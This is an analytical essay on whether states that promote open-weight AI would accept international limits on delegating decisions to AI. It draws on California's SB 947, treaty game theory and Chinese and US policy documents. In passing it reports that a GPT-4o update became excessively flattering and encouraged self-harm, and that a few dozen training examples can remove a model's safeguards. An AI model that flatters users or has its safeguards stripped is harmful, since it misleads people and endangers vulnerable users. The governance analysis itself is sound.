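# State promotion of open-weight AI and the prospects for international limits on delegating decisions to AI

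## What limits on delegation are, and how open weights affect them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that others can download it, modify it and run it on their own machines. Several governments support the release or adoption of such models, for reasons including industrial growth, independence from foreign suppliers and diplomatic influence. Some researchers and lawmakers want to limit delegation, which means handing a decision or task to an AI system that acts without a person approving each step. Such a limit reserves certain decisions for people or caps how much anyone may delegate to AI.

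Promoting open weights can make limits on delegation harder to enforce, because a company that runs a downloaded model can hand decisions to it without the enforcer seeing. It is therefore unclear whether a state that promotes open weights would accept an international limit on delegation, and whether its acceptance would have much effect.

### Open weights and open source

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes weights as the parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model outside the developer's app or application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests to the developer's servers. As a result, no single source has complete information about who uses the model.

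A model can be open-weight without being open source. In version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the leading models described as open source come without the training data and the training pipeline. These omissions hardly matter for a limit on delegation, because a firm that wants to automate its dismissals can run a model with just the weights and some freely available software.

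Releasing a model's weights also cannot be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two OpenAI models. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month.

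### Why anyone would limit delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. A firm that has a program add up its drivers' hours has handed over only a chore, but if the system reads the drivers' ratings, decides whom to dismiss and sends the letters, the firm has handed over a decision.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument for limits. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also in large part because they need people. An economy needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives people leverage. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, which wages largely fund,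 amounts to about 70%. If AI systems take over the work, people lose income, and with it much of their influence as consumers and taxpayers. The paper points to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can listen to their citizens less.

All of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner specified. Competition creates pressure to delegate, because a firm that keeps a person in every decision is likely to be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. States face similar pressure from other states. One institution also can't easily make up for problems in another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, for example, people have money but depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

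Dismissals are a small-scale example of how delegation to AI can remove human discretion. A manager who has to decide each case can hesitate, ask around, or refuse. One firm that hands these decisions to AI changes very little, but if most firms do, that discretion disappears from working life without anyone having decided that it should.

Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI autonomy in particular domains. They warn that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that if one country adopts limits alone, the most powerful economies may end up being those that did not. They therefore want international coordination, but even then they regard limits on AI influence as "stopgaps".

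This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and most of the measurements that would test it do not exist yet. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalls while most work still requires people, people keep their leverage. One can want a limit without accepting the whole argument. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's new law on automated dismissals, gave a more modest reason in a California Senate press release, saying that employers are adopting AI to save money and workers have no safeguards against it.

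### A rule on dismissals, and who could enforce it

McNerney's law, SB 947, is a small-scale example of a limit on delegation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the copy of the text on a bill-tracking site, GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the output, for instance through personnel files or witness interviews, and must drop the output if the person cannot. It must also tell the worker in writing. The law does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes, and it exempts uses that federal defence and space contracts require. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as a narrower version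 of one that Newsom vetoed the year before.

An international agreement could oblige every party to enact a stricter version, requiring that a person decide every dismissal. Authorities could try to enforce it through the model's developer, the company that hosts the model, the employer that deploys it, or the hardware. How effective each route would be depends on where the model runs.

| Point of enforcement | Closed model, through the developer's service | Downloaded model on rented machines | Downloaded model on the firm's own machines |
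|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Licence terms only | Licence terms only |
| Hosting company | Yes | Partly | No |
| Deploying organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Possible in future | Possible in future | Only if the firm's chips support it |

A delivery company might send ten thousand drivers' records a month to a closed model and ask it which drivers to drop. The developer knows who the customer is, can watch for the pattern and can close the account. Casper and colleagues list customer checks, misuse monitoring and usage policies among the ordinary tools of API access. If the company downloads a model instead, the developer can no longer see how the model is used. Training the model beforehand to refuse such requests would not help much. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove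 a safeguard within minutes. The only remaining control is the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) defends usage policies as a way to set shared norms, but concedes that violations are hard to detect and that differences between jurisdictions complicate legal action.

"Hosting company" can mean a platform that distributes weights or a cloud company that rents out machines. A platform can delist a model, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A cloud company knows who its customers are and could forbid automated dismissals in its contracts, but to check compliance it would have to inspect customers' workloads, which few would accept. Even so, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts cloud providers and hosting platforms among the actors with distinct opportunities to manage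 risk. But a firm can avoid both. Gomes notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on consumer hardware, away from any cloud monitoring.

Gomes places more hope in the chips themselves. Proposed mechanisms would let a chip produce a record of what it is running that outsiders can verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that hardware monitoring cannot catch every kind of threat and that some versions need specialised equipment. A more basic problem for the dismissal rule is that a record of which program ran does not show whether a manager weighed the result. Ranking a few hundred employees also takes so little computation that nobody would need a monitored data centre to do it. Hardware monitoring looks better suited to enforcing a cap on the total work that a large organisation hands to AI.

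The employer appears in every column, and California's enforcement also runs through the employer. The Labor Commissioner can investigate and issue citations, public prosecutors can sue, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. Self-hosting, which means running a downloaded model on hardware that the user owns or rents, can make it harder to show that the employer used such a system, because the employer may hold the only records, whereas a closed model's vendor may have invoices and logs that show what the employer did.

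### Limits on use and limits on release

The dismissal rule is a use limit, which means it binds whoever deploys an AI system, whichever model they use. A release limit restricts the publication or transfer of weights, for example by barring developers from publishing models above a certain level of capability. A state can tighten a use limit at any time, but a release limit works only if it applies before the weights are published. Webster (2026) writes in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that nobody can limit how a released model runs on someone else's server, and that withdrawing the model has no practical effect because copies are already online.

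Release limits also suit some dangers better than others. A developer worried about biological weapons can try to keep the relevant science out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report some success with filtering whole scientific domains, but they are much less sure about abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones. The ability to judge an employee's record is an extreme case, since it consists of reading, comparing and writing. There is no obvious way to filter training data so that a model can help a manager think about a dismissal but cannot decide one. A release limit that served the dismissal rule would probably have to hold back capable models in general, which is a large sacrifice for a rule about personnel decisions.

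An agreement between states can therefore be use-only, with use limits but no limits on releasing weights, or use-and-release, with both. Either form would require a state with an open-weight strategy (deliberate support for the release or adoption of open-weight models) to police its employers. A use-and-release agreement would also require the state to give up part of that strategy.

### How an open-weight strategy gets in the way

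Such a strategy can obstruct an agreement by removing points of enforcement, as in the table above, and by giving the state benefits it could lose under an agreement. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open-weight models attract governments because no vendor can withdraw them or impose a usage policy on them, and because an agency can adapt them on classified data without involving an outside company. Poorer countries may have even more to lose. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI work requires. A government without that infrastructure can still download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers.

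These obstacles both arise because a supplier cannot cut off users of an open-weight model. This protects a government's access, but it also means the supplier cannot cut off an employer that violates limits on delegation. The obstacles need different remedies. Better inspection of employers could make up for some of the lost enforcement, but it would not help a government that fears losing access to models. A treaty clause protecting open release would reassure that government, but it would not help catch violators.

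Gomes would object that the blame is misplaced, because restricting open weights without providing a supervised alternative pushes use into informal channels, where authorities can see less than before. This is a serious argument against release limits, but the developer of a self-hosted model still cannot see how it is used.

### Would it sign, would it comply, and would its models spoil compliance elsewhere?

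The main question has three parts, and a state could do well on one and badly on another. Would a state that promotes open weights sign a limit on delegation? Would it comply at home by inspecting its own employers and fining violators? Would the models its developers release undermine compliance abroad?

Under the dismissal rule, a state might sign and actively enforce the rule on its own territory while a delivery company in another signatory country downloads one of that state's models and uses it to dismiss drivers. The releasing state has not broken an agreement that restricts only use. The other country's inspectors have to enforce the rule against the company, although they had no say in the release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the risk management of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest" because they cross borders and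 resist control by a single developer. That interest may lead governments to negotiate, but they would still have to agree on who pays for the inspectors.

The main objection to treating open weights as an obstacle is a good one. A limit on use binds the deployer, whichever model it chooses. SB 947 covers any computational process derived from machine learning or statistics that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people, so an employer cannot escape it by using a publicly downloaded model. On this view, labour inspectors are the right enforcers rather than developers, because inspectors know what a lawful dismissal looks like.

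The objection is legally correct, but its practical force depends on leakage, the share of limited delegation that continues on self-hosted models after a limit takes effect. Suppose firms in a country made 10,000 dismissals a year by machine before the rule. If 200 of those still happen that way on self-hosted models, leakage is 2%, and open weights have barely weakened the agreement. If 4,000 do, leakage is 40%, and the duty on employers is mostly nominal. Leakage excludes rule-breaking on online services, some of which would continue even if nobody published another model. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, presumably mostly online services.

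Dismissals also make the objection look stronger than it is. A driver who is sacked knows it and has every reason to complain, as does someone whose bank refuses a loan. Much of the delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, such as investment decisions or the choice of suppliers, leaves nobody with a grievance and a letter to show an inspector. Leakage is likely to be higher for these decisions, especially if open-weight models are so close to the best closed ones that a firm loses almost nothing by switching.

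## Theory: when a state would sign a limit that its own policy weakens

A state that promotes open weights might still sign a limit on delegation if the benefits that remain after leakage outweigh what the state gives up by signing. Economists and political scientists have studied similar choices in treaties on pollution, tariffs and weapons. They were not writing about AI, and some of their results apply to it better than others.

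### Treaties without an enforcer

No court can make a state honour a treaty. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member must do at least as well by staying in as by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled such agreements and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share a resource.

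The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a version of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts and benefits from everyone's. Its net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where q is its own cut, Q is the total of all ten, and w and c are constants. A country that considers only its own net benefit cuts pollution by w/c, while one that considers the net benefit of all ten countries cuts ten times as much. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, these cuts are 40 and 400 units. Each country's net benefit is 3,800 if all act alone and 20,000 if all cooperate fully.

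Some of the countries can now sign an agreement and choose the cuts that are best for the signatories together. With three signatories, each of them earns 4,600, while each outsider earns 6,200 because it benefits from the extra cuts without making them. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would earn 5,600, so it stays out. No agreement with more than three members lasts, and one with three achieves about 12% of the possible gain. The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members cut less, and they have no reason to cut much less than before. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, an agreement can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them, but large agreements last only where cooperation adds little.

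Dealing with each other year after year helps countries cooperate, up to a point, because they could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single breach. According to the FAO text, this threat is hard to believe because once a country had cheated, everyone would gain by forgetting the threat and starting again. If countries can use only threats that they would carry out, many of them can cooperate fully when the gains from cooperation are small, but only a few can when the gains are large.

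Limits on delegation fit this model to the extent that one state's restraint benefits others. If states delegate partly to keep up with rivals, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a state that holds back loses output but reduces some of the pressure on its rivals to delegate. Those rivals would like it to hold back while they continue delegating. A rule on dismissals fits the model less well, since most of the people it protects live in the state that enforces it.

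The number of countries that matter also depends on what the agreement limits. A use limit needs many members because nearly every country has employers who could delegate decisions. A release limit needs only the few countries whose developers publish models close to the best closed ones. In the FAO's version of the model, two countries on their own always reach an agreement, but that model adds up every country's cuts. This suits pollution, where the air is much cleaner if nine of ten polluters cut their emissions. Restraint on releases does not add up in that way, because firms everywhere can still download models from a single state that keeps releasing them.

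### Signing what a state would do anyway

States comply with most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this is mainly because states sign treaties that are easy to comply with. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier pieces.

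On their account, the important measure is depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. A deeper treaty gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs heavier punishment. In their example, two countries start from tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country would answer a breach by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even the threat of suspending cooperation forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

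Scholars of the "managerial" school, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, think that states usually break treaties because the terms are vague, because they lack the capacity to comply, or because circumstances change. These scholars prefer technical help and dispute settlement to punishment. They may have a point about a dismissal rule, which a state could unintentionally fail to enforce if its labour inspectorate had never examined a firm's software. Downs and colleagues concede that some late Cold War arms treaties made deep cuts with little enforcement, although they doubt that the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept arming as before.

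A useful test of what a state's acceptance of a limit means is the limit's depth, or how much it requires the state to change what it would otherwise do. A state that already has a law like California's gives up little by signing an international version. A promise not to publish models above some level of capability requires no change if the state's developers had already decided to keep those models closed. Such promises may still be worth having, since they make it more awkward to change course later, but they are weak evidence that the state would accept a limit that required a substantial sacrifice.

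### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Two similar states are considering an agreement. Without one, each gets 0 and keeps releasing models. Under joint restraint, each state gains B = 10 and loses C = 6 in output that AI systems would have produced. A share L of the limited delegation leaks to self-hosted models, and that share produces neither this gain nor this loss. But it causes a different loss, D × L with D = 2, because firms that obey the limit lose business to self-hosted rivals. Each state values the freedom to release open weights at v.

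A use-and-release agreement stops the leakage but gives up open release, so each state's payoff is B − C − v. A use-only agreement keeps open release, and each state's payoff is (1 − L)(B − C) − L·D.

| Leakage L | Value of open release v | Use-only agreement pays | Use-and-release agreement pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.4 | 2 | Use-only |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Use-and-release |
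| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Use-only |
| 0.8 | 5 | −0.8 | −1 | No agreement |

The two agreements are worth the same to a state when v = L(B − C + D). At L = 0.5 the threshold is v = 3, so a state that values open release at less than 3 would give it up if the other state did too. At L = 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.6, because a use limit that leaks little does not need a release limit to support it.

A use-only agreement is worth signing if leakage is below two-thirds, and a use-and-release agreement is worth signing if v is below 4. If both figures are higher, the states sign nothing. A use-only agreement achieves very little when leakage is just under two-thirds. At L = 0.6 it is worth 0.4, a tenth of the 4 it would be worth without leakage. A state that cares strongly about open weights would still sign it sincerely, and most of the delegation would continue.

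### When one state's releases cause leakage for both

In the table, both states give up open release together. In practice each decides for itself, and firms in both can download whatever developers in either state publish. Suppose one state's releases are enough to keep leakage at 0.5 in both countries, and that v is again 2. Each state's payoff then depends on what the other does, as shown below.

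| | The other state closes | The other state stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It closes | 2 | −1 |
| It stays open | 1 | 1 |

A state that closes alone gives up open release, worth 2, and still has only a leaky use limit, worth 1, so it ends up with −1. Neither state therefore wants to close first, which makes it stable for both to stay open. Both states would prefer to be closed, and that outcome is also stable, because a state that reopened would fall from 2 to 1.

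Game theorists call this a coordination game. It differs from the pollution model, in which a country does best by staying out while others cut emissions. Here a state wants to close if it is confident that the other will. A state that closes loses 2 for certain and gains 3 if the other closes too, so it should close only if it thinks the chance of that is above two-thirds. The more a state has built on open weights, the more confident it needs to be. The threshold is one-third at v = 1 and nine-tenths at v = 2.7.

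Open release makes it easier for a state to go first, because it can suspend releases for six months and resume them if the other state doesn't follow. This limits the state's loss if its trust is misplaced. The loss may still not be small, because users who switch to the other state's models in the meantime may not come back.

A third state can undo the closed outcome. Suppose it values open release at 4 and goes on publishing. Leakage in the first two states is then 0.5 whatever they do, so each gets −1 by staying closed and 1 by reopening, and both reopen. The use limit survives in its leaky form, but the release limit is gone. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the result depends on the least restrained participant rather than on total effort. If the third state also valued open release at 2, all three could stay closed, but each would have to trust two others. A state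 that treats the others' choices as independent would need to think each was at least about 82% likely to close.

The third state's models also have to be good enough to undermine the release limit. If they could support leakage of only 10%, the first two states would get 1.4 each by staying closed and 1 by reopening, so the limit would hold. It fails once the third state's models alone can support leakage of more than about 17%. The frontier lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, is therefore a poor guide on its own to whether the limit will hold, because a lagging model may still be able to do the delegated job.

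Copies that firms downloaded before the agreement have the same effect as a third state that never closes. If old models keep leakage at 20%, a state gets 0.8 from closing and 1 from staying open. For work that needs the newest models, this problem fades as the old copies fall behind. Ranking employees for dismissal probably doesn't need the newest models, so an agreement to stop releases may already be too late for that use.

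### Whether a signatory would police its own firms

The analysis so far assumes that both states enforce the use limit at home, but they may not. If there is no leakage, and half of the benefit of 10 comes from a state's own restraint and half from the other's, each state gets 10 − 6 = 4 when both comply. A state that signs but never inspects its firms gets 5, because it still benefits from the other's restraint and loses no output. Both states therefore have an incentive not to enforce the limit, and if neither enforces it, both get 0.

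If 8 of the 10 came from a state's own restraint, the state would gain 2 by restraining itself even without a treaty. It would have no reason to cheat, but its signature would change nothing, which is the shallow cooperation that Downs and colleagues describe. In this example, states need a treaty to limit use exactly when they are tempted to break it, so somebody has to check that they comply.

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), two states in an arms race could usually both save money by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could let the other side's inspectors in. But inspections create their own difficulty, because inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

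In their model, a state that arms secretly pays a cost k, and its effort succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the effort with probability τ. S is the total value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. A deal without inspections can hold if

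δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it expects to gain by arming. If the other side's spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states need no inspections. Otherwise inspections have to raise τ, but not so far that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the lowest τ that deters cheating is above the highest τ that is safe, no deal is possible. Without the danger of such exploitation, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyard, but not military aircraft, which looked too much like civilian planes.

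A release limit, like the limit on battleships, can be checked from outside. Releases are public, so a rival government can download a new model and test whether it exceeds the agreed capability without entering the other state's laboratories. A state could still pass weights to favoured firms in secret.

A use limit is closer to the case of aircraft, because delegated and human decisions can look alike from outside. To confirm that managers really decide on dismissals, inspectors would need personnel files, internal messages and the firm's software. With open weights, inspectors have no vendor's logs, so they need even more access to the firm to be equally sure.

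How much Coe and Vaynman's problem matters depends on the delegated decision. A foreign government learns little of military value from how a delivery company sacks its drivers, and the national labour inspectorate could do most of the checking. For decisions inside an army, an intelligence service or a weapons manufacturer, the problem applies in full. States seem much more likely to agree on verified limits for employers than for their own security services.

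Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, so that nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The economic cost might have been too high, and the model does not cover such bargains. A release limit adopted to support a use limit is the same type of bargain, because it gives up a valuable civilian activity to make violations easier to see. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma: states want to curb competition in military technology but do not want to limit valuable civilian uses.

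Coe and Vaynman also suggest less burdensome remedies, such as a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state complies. The inspector could visit a firm without revealing its trade secrets, if both states trusted him or her to be impartial and resist spies. Better sensors would also help. For a missile factory, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Monitored chips might play a similar role in verifying a cap on the total work handed to AI, though not in verifying the dismissal rule.

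### Several interests inside one state

The worked example gives each state a single value, v, for open release. Within a state, though, a developer that gives away its weights to attract users may put v at 5, and a labour ministry may put it at 0. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes negotiations as a game on two boards. A leader bargains with foreign governments on one and with ministries, parties and interest groups on the other. A state's win-set is the set of agreements that would get enough support at home. Two states can agree only on something in both their win-sets.

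"Enough support" can come from outside parliament. Putnam counts any process that a government needs to carry out an agreement, including the cooperation of a powerful ministry or the army, so the idea also applies to states that are not democracies. If developers can block a release limit, the relevant v is theirs rather than the labour ministry's. At L = 0.5, a developer with v = 5 would reject a use-and-release agreement but could accept a use-only one.

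Putnam's main case gives some reason for optimism. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national product, Japan pledged to seek 7% growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. A state that promotes open weights may have similar factions, such as trade unions, security officials, or developers of closed models who want fewer free competitors. Even if a release limit looks impossible from abroad, a foreign concession might be enough to help these factions win the domestic argument.

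A government may also sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to carry it out, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The legislature might refuse to pass the law needed to implement it, or a developer might publish its weights before the law takes effect. Whether a release comes from bad faith or weakness makes no difference to the other state, which in the coordination game above needs to be at least two-thirds sure that no release will happen.

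A government's weak control over its developers can help it in negotiations. Its negotiator can say that they would never accept a limit on releasing model weights, and so secure an agreement that limits only use. But if the government later wants both states to stop releasing open weights, the other state will remember that claim and have reason to doubt that the government can make its developers comply.

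### Unequal states, payments and better inspection

Real states differ in how much they value open release, and a payment from one to another can sometimes make closing worthwhile for both. Keep L = 0.5, and suppose one state values open release at 4 and the other at 1. If both stay open, each gets 1. If both close, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3. The first state refuses to close, even though the total would rise from 2 to 3. If the second paid it between 1 and 2 to close, both would be better off than if they stayed open. The payment could be money or something like guaranteed access to closed models.

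The payment would have to come in instalments, because a state that has taken the money can still publish its weights a year later, and nobody can then recall them. With several potential payers, each would also prefer that another paid. The FAO text includes a simulation of this problem for rich countries that pay poorer ones to protect species. No more than three payers could sustain cooperation in a case where full cooperation among twenty would have added about 182 to their joint benefit, while as many as 23 could sustain it when the gain from full cooperation was only 0.2.

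Payments also matter for states that download open-weight models but release none. If two producers agreed to limit both use and release, these states would lose access to future models without having a say, so they may oppose the agreement even if they support the limit on use.

Better inspection of employers might also reduce leakage. Suppose it cut leakage from 0.5 to 0.2. The use-only agreement would then be worth 2.8 to a state before the cost of inspectors, compared with 2 for a use-and-release agreement at v = 2. The state could spend up to 0.8 on inspection and still do at least as well as it would by giving up open release. It also wouldn't need to trust the other state to end open release. A government that says it can accept limits on delegation and keep its open-weight strategy should therefore be willing to pay for inspectors, and its budget for them is some evidence of whether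 it is sincere. Whether inspection can reduce leakage that far on machines that firms own is an empirical question.

If inspection isn't enough, states still need a way to restrict open release together. For climate change, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that states could credibly use strong trade restrictions to enforce a treaty, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. A similar split might suit AI, with a use agreement open to every country and a release agreement among the few whose models cause most of the leakage. The release agreement could be set to take effect only once all of those countries had ratified it, so that none would have to restrict release while waiting for the others. This would remove the main risk of going first. It would not help if one of them valued open release so highly that it preferred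 the leaky use limit.

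## Official documents: why China and the United States promote open weights

In the worked example, v was the value of open release to each state. No government publishes such a number, but China and the United States have both published their reasons for supporting open-weight models. These reasons give some idea of what each state would lose under a limit on use, and what it would lose only under a limit on release.

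### The American argument

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a short section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Most of the reasons it gives are domestic. Startups can adapt an open model without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government agencies can use one on sensitive data that they cannot send to a vendor. Academics need access to weights, and often to training data, for rigorous experiments.

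The White House's foreign-policy argument is that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It does not explain how one leads to the other. Presumably a university in Nairobi that teaches with an American model produces graduates who know how to adapt it, local firms then build products on it, and later American models and services work more easily with what those firms already have. The White House also wants the leading open models to be "founded on American values", so it seems to care about the answers a standard model gives its users as well as who profits from it. The same plan directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party directives, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes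 in *Trump's Plan for AI*.

This kind of influence is limited because Washington cannot order a supplier to cut off a customer who has already downloaded the model. The plan also calls for gaining influence abroad by exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and those packages can include closed models. With a release limit, the United States would therefore lose some of the influence that the White House hopes to gain from AI, but probably not all of it.

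Some administration officials disagreed with the section on open weights. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials were still divided in August 2026, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" while others were considering restrictions. The White House's public position has changed little, and its statement to Reuters on 24 November 2026 expressed "strong support" for open models.

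### What the White House asked agencies to do

Under the plan, developers decide whether to release their models, and the federal government's role is only to create a supportive environment. The plan recommends five actions for doing so. Several involve the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme through which the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives researchers access to computing power and other AI resources.

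| Recommended action | Agency or programme | Specific to open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts | NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NSF's NAIRR pilot | No |
| Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software | NAIRR pilot | No |
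| Build a lasting organisation to run NAIRR | NAIRR | No |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research and development | OSTP | No |
| Bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models | National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department | Yes |

Only the last action is specifically about open models. The other four would help someone train and publish a model, but they would also help a closed developer or a university chemist, and all four could continue under a limit on releasing weights. None of the five actions pays or requires a company to publish weights.

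Agencies have carried out some of this. In 2025 NSF invited bids to run a NAIRR operations centre. In August of that year it also committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chip company Nvidia, to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. That grant is better evidence of support for openness than anything in the table, because it pays for models that their developer will publish. OSTP has been slower, and in August 2026 Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that it still owed an AI plan, presumably the research plan in the table. Stan also points out that open-weight AI was not among the 15 technologies the White House had just listed as critical to national security. The omission is weak evidence that openness was not a strategic priority, since such a list would more naturally name a technology than a way of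 distributing it, but the list would have been an easy place to show that it was one.

In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, Nathan Lambert, an American open-model researcher, notes that startups were mostly building on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. American startups can therefore get many of the domestic benefits of open models even if the models are Chinese. The geostrategic benefit requires American models, which may be why the White House paired the two arguments.

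### China's domestic plans

Chinese planners supported open source before China had large AI models. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2021, promised support for open-source communities and encouraged companies to open their software code and hardware designs. This passage was about digital technology in general.

The State Council, China's cabinet, applied the idea to AI in August 2025 in its guidelines for AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines call for open-source AI communities that pool models, tools and datasets, and for projects with international influence. They also encourage universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and the assessment of teachers' work.

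These guidelines treat open source as a means to their main goal, adoption. The State Council wants the penetration of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, so the target directly concerns delegation. An agent would count towards the target whether it drafted a letter for a manager to approve or sent the letter itself. A rule that a person must decide every dismissal would hardly affect the figure, but a cap on the total work that firms hand to AI would conflict with the target.

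The guidelines also tell authorities to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment and to reduce the impact on jobs. An official who wanted to limit delegation could cite this passage, although assessing a risk is much weaker than forbidding the activity that causes it. The rough equivalent in the American plan is the White House's promise that AI will complement people's work and not replace it.

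The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continue in the same direction and call for carrying out AI Plus in full. The United States has no comparable adoption target, but the White House argues that a technology's uses ultimately create growth and jobs. It also recommends removing "onerous regulation" and keeping federal AI funds away from states with burdensome AI laws. A law like California's SB 947 could conflict with those recommendations even if nobody had ever published a model's weights.

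### Openness in Chinese foreign policy

Chinese officials speak more freely about sharing AI when they address other countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China presented its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full. The plan describes AI as an international public good and calls for cross-border open-source communities, open sharing of technical documentation and lower barriers to using AI. It connects these measures to development in the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

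The plan's wording leaves China some room to restrict releases. The plan calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" without defining what is sensitive, so a government could later declare its most capable models sensitive and keep them in the country without contradicting the plan. It also calls for a compliance system for open source and for safety guidelines that open-source communities would follow.

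Another passage proposes that countries explore ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Tracing would help enforce a limit on delegation. However, the plan also encourages open-source sharing, which makes tracing harder, and does not explain how to reconcile the two.

President Xi Jinping made a similar pairing when he opened the same conference in July 2026. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he first recommends seizing a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, collaboration and sharing. He then recommends keeping AI secure and controllable, with laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems that ensure it is "always under human control". He also asks how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decision-making, a question close to the one behind limits on delegation.

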